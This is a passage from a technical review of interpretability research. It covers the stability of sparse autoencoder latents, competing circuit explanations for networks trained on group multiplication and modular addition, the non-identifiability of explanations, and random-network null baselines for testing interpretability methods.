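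In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared individual latents across 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often, and mostly on word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction.

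Although the individual unstable latents differed between seeds, together they covered nearly the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often use different axes for a shared region. In a plane, for example, any two perpendicular directions work equally well as axes. But the region's effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the whole space, so two regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. The result still suggests reporting the subspace instead of the separate latents wherever the latents aren't reproducible.

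### Whether a new prior is progress

SpaDE, Temporal Feature Analysis and the Spatial-SAE each replace one prior with another. Each does best on data that resemble its assumptions, as one would expect if the assumptions matter. This is arguably progress because Lubana et al. and Mencattini et al. first measured how activations vary across tokens or patches and then built a prior to match. Those measurements don't depend on the SAE, so others can check them separately.

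Newer designs also drop the assumption that one number can describe how a concept appears. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) map each concept's strength across the image. When a handwritten digit moves across the frame, a standard SAE keeps switching to other latents, while their model keeps the same concepts active and changes where they are active. Their model builds the image by convolution, which assumes that a concept can appear in the same form at different places, but it assumes nothing about time.

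Song and colleagues propose consistency across seeds as a standard for judging all SAEs. If a latent disappears when someone retrains the SAE, nobody can replicate a finding about it, and the work of interpreting it has to start again. They argue that even if SAEs are only useful decompositions with no single correct answer, a decomposition is more useful if it is stable. They also argue that stability matters to people who care more about circuits than single features, because a circuit built from unstable features is hard to verify.

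Consistency is a reasonable requirement for a scientific instrument, but a strong enough prior can produce it regardless of the data. An SAE with a fixed dictionary would have the same dictionary on every run, whatever the network. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that Archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary to combinations of data points to stabilise it, are more stable because every run starts from the same initial values. The same paper improves agreement between seeds by aligning the encoder with the decoder, which removes some of the freedom that the objective leaves open. Neither kind of agreement shows that the network uses the concepts in the dictionary, and SAEs can yield plausible latents even from networks with random weights.

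Gerasimov and colleagues offer some evidence that SAEs can be made more stable without fitting much worse. They pooled latents from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them as the starting point for a brief training run. The resulting SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and explained almost as much variance. But all the source SAEs were of the same type, so the selection would also have kept latents that result from their shared assumptions.

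Costa and Tolooshams show how such a shared assumption can look like a discovery. They measure the interaction between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

the overlap of their directions multiplied by the average product of their strengths. Two directions with a large overlap don't interact at all if they are never active together. If the encoder and decoder share the same unit-length weights and there is no bias, accurate reconstruction pushes latents that are active together towards right angles. Biases or separate encoder weights relax this pressure. Someone who finds that related concepts have perpendicular directions may therefore have measured the encoder's design instead of the network's.

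Interventions can test latents without relying on the SAE's objective. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how Gemma-2-2B's output scores changed each time. If a latent were a reusable component with a fixed role, the changes should point in roughly the same direction. They rarely did, in any of the three SAE designs. The effects of latents involved in facts, such as a city's country, usually spread over several directions. The effects of latents involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had little common structure, which makes sense if the output depends on what the model is copying. Such a latent may still do one consistent job, but its direction in the dictionary doesn't describe that job. The SAE objective covers only one layer's activations, so a better prior over those activations need not make the effects on the output simpler.

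## What a circuit explanation assumes

A dictionary of concepts doesn't explain how a network computes its output. For that, researchers look for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, and try to describe each circuit as an algorithm. This kind of reverse engineering assumes several things in advance:

- There is one algorithm to find.
- The algorithm uses only a small part of the network on any input, and its parts do separate jobs.
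- It resembles something a person would write, such as a short series of logic gates, instead of thousands of small corrections that happen to add up to the right answer.
- Networks trained in similar ways on similar tasks use the same algorithm, so that lessons from a small network carry over to others. Researchers call this universality.

Researchers rarely defend these assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field tacitly assumes the first. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) openly assumes the second, because a network without separate parts couldn't be taken apart.

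### Two readings of the same networks

These assumptions are easiest to test on a task whose mathematics is fully understood. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations, and doing one permutation after another always gives a permutation. Each permutation also has an inverse that undoes it, so the 120 permutations form what mathematicians call a group. Several teams have trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and output their product $ab$, which means $b$ followed by $a$.

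Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. They had a reason to look for this, since earlier work had found that networks add numbers on a clock face with sines and cosines, which is a special case. They proposed that the network stores $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

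$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest for the identity matrix, so the correct answer $c = ab$ gets the highest score.

The evidence came from the outputs, the weights and the hidden layer. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores and nearly all of the variance in its input weights. In the hidden units associated with the main representation, only 11% of the variance corresponded to the product $\rho(ab)$, but removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

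In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture but started from the individual hidden units. Each input permutation's contribution to a unit took one of only a few distinct values, and these matched the cosets of some subgroup. Cosets divide a group into classes of equal size. For example, sorting the 120 permutations by where they send item 1 gives five cosets of 24.

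A simplified example shows how a network could use this. Suppose a unit checks whether $ab$ sends item 1 to place 5. Permutation $b$ sends item 1 to some place $k$, and $a$ moves whatever is in some place $m$ to place 5, so $ab$ sends item 1 to place 5 exactly when $k = m$. The unit gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts $k$'s value from $m$'s. The result is zero only if the places match. A ReLU unit also outputs zero when the result is negative, so a second unit with the signs reversed has to detect those mismatches. Twenty-five such checks, one for each item and place, identify the product.

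Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six, and found this pattern in over 99% of the hidden units. Removing the units that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks. They also tested predictions of the coset account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit detect both kinds of mismatch, reduced the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

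Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For the main representation in Chughtai and colleagues' network, the trace equals the number of items a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The permutation $abc^{-1}$ leaves one item in place for each item that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, so the trace is 4 for the correct answer and 2 for an answer that differs from it by one swap. A network that counts the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ would rank the answers the same way without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation whose matrices are the numbers 1 and −1.

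### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had both described real properties of the units but had missed how the units work together. In the main representation, each permutation corresponds to a matrix that shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each unit computes the position of one shuffled vector along a fixed direction. This position is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and it takes at most five values, one per coset, as Stander and colleagues had found.

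The new account also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, when Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to learn the two about equally often. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common representation needs a set of only 5 vectors, while the other needs 10. A complete circuit requires a unit for every pair of vectors, so the more common representation takes at least 25 units and the other at least 100.

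Interventions hadn't settled the dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. They therefore asked whether each explanation could support a proof about the network's accuracy. The method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which its correct answer beats the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin exceeds this limit for an input, the real network must get that input right.

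We can check all 14,400 pairs of permutations directly without a circuit explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster. Wu and colleagues tried using explanations to speed up proofs for 100 networks.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Shuffled vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
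| Shuffled vectors, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues could see what was wrong in many of the failures. Some networks lacked units for certain pairs of vectors, and others used different directions where the account required a single one. The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence because it depends on how Wu and colleagues translated an informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic. The shuffled-vector account is the best of the three, but it explains only about half of the networks, even though all the networks show both of the properties found earlier.

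### Whether networks share an algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues chose the task to test universality. They distinguish a strong form, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which the networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. Across 50 random seeds, networks differed in which representations they learned and how many, so Chughtai and colleagues rejected the strong form. They accepted the weak form because every network seemed to use the algorithm they had described. That argument became weaker when others disputed their account of the algorithm.

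The same question arose over modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. With the numbers 0 to 58, 58 + 3 gives 2. Networks place each number on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The "pizza" algorithm adds the two points as vectors, giving a vector that points halfway between them. The sum gets shorter as the points move apart and vanishes when they are opposite. In 2023, Zhong and co-workers reported that transformers with ordinary attention learned the clock and transformers with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza.

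In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined networks that Zhong and co-workers had released. They analyzed all the units that used the same frequency as a group, rather than interpreting them one at a time. In the supposed clock network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in such a group, and the points filled a disc, as vector addition predicts. Its units also responded less to numbers that were far apart, a supposed mark of a pizza network. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus (a doughnut shape). They treat the disc as a projection of the torus and count both as one family.

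Whether two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks thought to use different algorithms, called the "clock" and the "pizza", both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite low-level differences. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and several groups with different spacings together leave a single candidate. Many networks look alike when described abstractly enough, so a claim of universality needs to specify the level of description in advance.

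### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

An explanation is identifiable if the available observations single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by having researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. An explanation is then identifiable if it alone has the lowest error among those allowed, ignoring harmless differences such as relabelling.

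The paper separates two causes of failure. One is underspecification, where too little is observed to choose between explanations. Suppose two units always have the same value in the recorded data. A probe that reads the first unit, the second or any mixture of the two would fit the data equally well. The remedy is to restrict the allowed explanations. For instance, a squared penalty on the probe's weights would select the equal mixture, although this wouldn't make it the true explanation.

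A behaviour is overdetermined when several mechanisms are each enough to produce it. Suppose a network stores the same bit in two units and outputs 1 if either is on. A circuit with either unit alone reproduces the behaviour, and the two circuits are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits can't decide between them. Switching the units off separately and then together shows that either is enough, which rules out both single-unit explanations. In large networks, redundant mechanisms may be active only in some contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

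### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues measured how bad the problem can get in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

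Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. The team ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second strategy, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for units whose states match its variables when she intervenes on them. The team tested two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

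As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second strategy. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers can't choose among so many explanations by preferring simple or sparse ones. They also ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

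These counts exaggerate how many fundamentally different explanations there are. They treat two circuits as different even if only one connection differs, or if the same algorithm runs in different units. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so it constrains explanations only weakly. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, though only up to four gates. But the search also missed some explanations, because it skipped the largest circuits and never assigned one gate to several units.

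A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has done a comparable count for a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They also consider the view that the problem doesn't matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions, and an engineer may be satisfied with any explanation that lets her predict and control a network.

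### When the map does the computing

The second strategy needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every network matches every algorithm if any invertible map is allowed.

Suppose a layer passes on two bits, $a$ and $b$, and later layers compute whether they differ. A researcher claims that the layer has already computed the answer, $d$. The map from $(a, b)$ to $(d, b)$ is invertible, since $d$ and $b$ determine $a$. If she swaps $d$ between two runs and maps the result back to $a$ and $b$, the output changes exactly as her claim predicts, but only because the map itself computes $d$.

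Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Unless researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, they have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

One reply is that the choice of maps was always part of the claim. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links the question of what a system computes to which operations on it may count as evidence. It also notes that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that affects the output and is represented nonlinearly. This is weak support for linear maps, because most searches use them and would probably miss such a variable. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about arbitrary linear maps, which some consider too permissive and others too restrictive.

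*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out a high score for an incompatible one. Even a researcher who believes in a single true algorithm therefore has to show that the evidence singles it out. If the evidence doesn't, she should report all the explanations that fit.

### Splitting weights into simple parts

Another response is to state the assumptions and build them into the method. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components and trains these components to meet explicit requirements. In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, each component must be simple, and the network should need as few components as possible on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded components must also leave the output unchanged.

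Together these requirements favour a short description of what the network does on each input, as in minimum description length. Bushnaq and colleagues build components from rank-one matrices, each the product of a column and a row. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size takes only 2,000 numbers to specify. This also saves memory, since storing every component as a full set of weights would take many times as much space as the network itself.

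Requiring an explanation to use few components on each input helps to choose between decompositions that are otherwise equally good. For example, the matrix of a layer that copies a point in the plane unchanged can be written as a sum of two rank-one parts, one for each axis, using any pair of perpendicular axes. If every input lies along one of two perpendicular directions, a decomposition along those directions needs only one part per input, while a decomposition along tilted axes needs both.

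The main innovation is the removal test. An earlier method tested random removals, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ones. Suppose 1,000 components seem unnecessary on some input, and half of them each push an output up by one unit while the rest each push it down by one. Removing all of them leaves the output unchanged. Removing a random half typically shifts it by about 16 units, but removing only those that push down shifts it by 500. The test still can't resolve every case of overdetermination. If a network stores two copies of a bit and either is enough, a decomposition can label either copy as the necessary one and pass.

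Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Under standard training objectives, it balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a sparse dictionary. Its components were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoders and showed less feature splitting. Some described computations spread over several attention heads, which are hard to find by studying one head at a time. The researchers also used the components to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. A successful edit is better evidence for an explanation than a plausible label, because it tests a prediction about what the weights do.

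The model is tiny by current standards, and the assumption of separate parts is still unproven. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that anyone who claims to have found the true mechanisms in a realistic network must first accept that such mechanisms exist. They also leave open what kind of description should be short, which is again the problem of choosing a reference machine.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model over a hundred times larger. They note that weights can otherwise be decomposed in more than one way, so they tie each component to features that it reads from or writes to the activations. They recovered mechanisms behind a well-known circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The constraint makes the problem more manageable, but any mistaken assumption about the features now affects the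 account of the weights too.

### Training networks to fit the assumption

Parameter decomposition assumes that an existing network has separable parts. Researchers can instead train a network to make this assumption more likely to hold. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each unit has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits found in these models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's units while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This is evidence against overdetermination, because a complete backup route would have kept the model working.

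*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights have a meaning. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, a far larger fraction than in a dense comparison model. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the share of explained weights higher overall than among the nonzero weights alone.

Sparse models have two drawbacks. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they keep only some of their language-modelling capability, and explaining a sparse model doesn't yet explain the dense models people use. The paper tries to connect the two with bridges, linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. The training requires that predictions stay good when some layers come from one model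 and some from the other. But two models that pass this test can still compute their activations in different ways, so a circuit found in the sparse model is a hypothesis about the dense one that still has to be tested there.

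## Stating priors and testing them

A circuit, a probe result or a dictionary entry is a hypothesis about a network, and how much to believe it depends on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Statisticians state and test such assumptions by writing down a complete model, simulating data from it, asking experts what they expect, and repeating the analysis with other priors. Interpretability researchers have added a check that few other sciences can copy. They run a method on a network that can't contain what they are looking for.

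### Simulating data from a prior

A generative model is a recipe for producing data. It combines a prior over parameters $\theta$ with a likelihood that turns parameters into observations $y$. Anyone who has written down both can draw parameters from the prior, generate a fake dataset from them, and repeat. The fake datasets follow the prior predictive distribution,

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

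In a prior predictive check, the analyst looks at these datasets and asks whether they are plausible.

Sarma and Kay (2020), in *Prior Setting in Practice*, use an experiment that works well as an example. Its participants hold either a constricted or an expansive posture, then pump up a virtual balloon that earns a point per pump but may burst at any time. No balloon takes more than 128 pumps. The model is

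$$\text{pumps}_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i), \qquad \log \lambda_i = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{condition}_i,$$

where the condition is 0 for the constricted posture and 1 for the expansive one. The average number of pumps is therefore $e^\alpha$ in the constricted posture, and the expansive posture multiplies it by $e^\beta$.

Suppose an analyst gives $\alpha$ a normal prior with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 0.4. This puts the average at around 37 pumps, with less than a 0.1% chance of an average above 128. She gives $\beta$ a standard normal prior. The sum $\alpha + \beta$ then has a standard deviation of 1.08, and in about 12% of simulated experiments the average in the expansive posture exceeds 128 pumps, which is impossible. Reducing the standard deviation of $\beta$ to 0.2 lowers this to 0.3%. Neither prior looks wrong by itself, so she would probably have missed the problem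 without simulating.

The same check applies to neural networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran a prior predictive simulation of an untrained network when they drew random weights and recorded which functions resulted. A sparse autoencoder's prior can also be tested. If someone used it to generate activations for a whole passage, each token's concepts would be unrelated to its neighbours', which is obviously unlike real text. But a simulation exposes a bad prior only if somebody recognises the results as absurd, and nobody has intuitions about the inner workings of a language model that are as firm as the limit of 128 pumps.

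### Asking people for their priors

Elicitation turns what a person knows into a probability distribution. A common method is to ask for a median and quartiles, then fit a curve to the answers. Sarma and Kay cite evidence that people do better if they draw a histogram, and that they reason more easily about "10 in 100" than about "10%". For a claim about a network, one could ask colleagues how many out of 100 similar claims they expect to pass a decisive test.

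To find out how practitioners choose priors, Sarma and Kay surveyed 50 people, most of them at least moderately knowledgeable about Bayesian statistics, and interviewed nine of them. Everyone received the balloon experiment, the model, and the results of 22 earlier studies, in which the average number of pumps ranged from 24.6 to 44.1. They then set the centre and width of each prior with an interactive graph. One group saw the prior on the scale of the parameter, another saw it converted to pumps or to a ratio, and the third group saw simulated experiments. The priors varied a lot within each group and did not differ substantially between groups, so at least in this small sample, showing people prior predictive simulations didn't bring their priors closer together.

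Statisticians often recommend a "weakly informative" prior, which deliberately leaves out some of what the analyst knows but still makes absurd values unlikely. Sarma and Kay judged that 22 of the 50 respondents wanted such a prior for $\alpha$ and 26 wanted one for $\beta$. For $\alpha$, 15 of the 22 gave impossible values a probability below 5%. For $\beta$, the 26 respondents' choices covered the tool's entire range of widths, from 0.2 to 1. With a normal prior centred on zero, a width of 0.2 means 95% confidence that posture multiplies the number of pumps by between 0.68 and 1.48, while a width of 1 expands that range to between 0.14 and 7.1. Sarma and Kay couldn't tell whether respondents really expected such different effects or had misread the logarithmic scale.

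In the interviews, people mostly combined three strategies: matching the centre of the prior to a value they expected, adjusting the width until some interval held about 95% of the probability, and judging by eye how much of the curve lay beyond a certain point. Those who knew about psychology's replication crisis, in which many published effects failed to reappear when studies were repeated, tended to choose narrow priors around zero. Some chose a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal, in case they were wrong.

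One interviewee would have preferred a flat prior from −10 to 10. If that range refers to $\beta$ itself, the prior gives an 84% probability that posture raises or lowers the number of pumps by more than a factor of five. As with the uniform prior on sex ratios, a prior meant to express ignorance on one scale implies something implausible on another.

The respondents were a convenience sample, recruited mainly through Twitter, and they set priors for somebody else's experiment. They might agree more in their own fields. But if experienced people mean such different things by "weakly informative", a paper should report the actual distribution.

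### Changing the prior

Once a prior is explicit, other people can replace it and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose the estimate from the balloon data alone is $\beta = 0.4$, or 49% more pumps in the expansive posture, with a standard error of 0.2. The table shows the best estimate under the narrowest and widest priors that respondents could choose, assuming all distributions are normal.

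| Standard error of the data | Prior width 0.2 | Prior width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% more pumps | 47% more pumps |
| 0.05 | 46% more pumps | 49% more pumps |

The prior matters so much with the noisier data that reporting only one of these estimates would mislead readers. The analyst can state in a sentence that the choice hardly matters with the more precise data.

For a yes-or-no claim, it helps to calculate how low the prior would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a method reports a concept in 90% of the networks that have it and in 5% of those that don't. A positive report then multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 18. A prior of 0.3 rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89, and the concept is more likely present than absent for any prior above about 0.053.

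The 5% in that calculation is an assumption. If the researcher then runs the method on networks with random weights and it reports the concept in 60% of them, a positive report multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the prior of 0.3 rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39.

| Prior | Posterior if the false-positive rate is 5% | Posterior if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
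| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A sceptic who starts with a prior of 0.1 and believes the false-positive rate is 5% ends up more convinced than an enthusiast who starts at 0.5 and knows the rate is 60%. In this example, measuring the false-positive rate helps more than arguing about the prior.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If there is no real effect in any of 1,000 tests, about 50 will still be significant at the 5% level.

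*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe did better than guessing.

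The paper treats those correlations as the easy case, since a correction for multiple tests should remove them. Effects far above chance but no larger than in a random network are harder, because no correction removes them. They arise because a random network preserves information about its input. The word "dreadful" still gets a different vector from "wonderful", and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

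The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with a computational null, a network that lacks the mechanism in question, instead of comparing it with guessing. The researcher picks a test statistic $T$, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network. She then applies the whole method to $B$ random networks and computes $T$ for each. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

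If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the draws, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any $B$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

In the worked example, a researcher could use this test to lower the false-positive rate back to 5%, but would also miss some real concepts because the standard is stricter. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 50%, a positive result would raise the probability from the prior of 0.3 to about 0.81.

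*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. None of them was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
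- **The location of places in Pythia-160M.** Here the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. A probe could explain about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. The paper says that much of the part-of-speech information is already in the word vectors and survives random layers. The test measures what training adds to that information.

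### What a null can't fix

The paper separates four ways for an explanation to go wrong, and a null helps with only some of them.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A correlation passes because the researcher tried hundreds | Corrections for multiple tests, more data, more seeds |
| Misspecification | Even the best linear probe reads the concept badly | Reporting the remaining error, allowing other kinds of explanation |
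| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits fit equally well | More interventions, reporting both circuits |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe decodes a concept, and the researcher claims that the network computes it | Computational nulls, a more modest claim |

The paper proposes that researchers make these failures visible by declaring their queries, admissible explanations and measure of error. For a typical probe, the queries are the labels of new inputs, the admissible explanations are linear maps, and the error is the rate of wrong answers. For a circuit, the queries might be the network's outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off. A researcher could still declare a task that favours the explanation she likes, but readers would see that she had considered only a few candidates. If some explanation already fits perfectly, she also can't make the answer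 unique by dropping queries, because that never reduces the number of explanations that fit.

The paper also suggests putting an explicit prior over the explanations themselves and updating it with Bayes' rule. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between two circuits, the posterior stays divided between them. This would show the uncertainty more honestly than a single diagram, but it requires specifying how probable the measurements are under each circuit, which is rarely straightforward.

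### What happened when people ran the comparison

The practice of stating and testing priors began with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these maps still looked plausible after they had randomised the network's weights. A map that mainly traces a dog's outline looks sensible regardless of what the network has learned about dogs.

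Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained word vectors.

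To score a latent, a language model describes what activates it, then uses that description to judge whether marked words in new text activate it. The score is an AUC, and for the largest model the underlying curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored near chance, so latents do score poorly when there is no consistent structure to describe.

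Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from language itself. Most words and topics are rare, so the input may already be a sparse combination of many features. If $x = Dz$, with a dictionary $D$ and a sparse code $z$, then a random layer that multiplies $x$ by $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse code and a new dictionary. In toy experiments, random ReLU networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers do not determine which effect explains the scores.

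The trained and random networks did differ on another measure. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the words that activate each latent, which is zero if only one word activates it. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "small", at every depth. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth. In the examples shown for the largest model, two latents from the first layer had entropies of 0.01 and 0.05, and two from a late layer had 0.45 and 0.74. Some latents in the trained networks responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. These latents, which are probably the ones researchers care about most, don't stand out in the average score.

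Trained models can beat the null. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and another in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In their own results, the random version of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

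### Randomising the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine which latents respond to which inputs stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and the dictionary. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each dictionary direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

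The table gives average results over three seeds for one autoencoder design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is measured using the single latent that best predicts a concept, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
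|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. "Surprisingly close" would be a fairer summary than "match", because the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. Across all their models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

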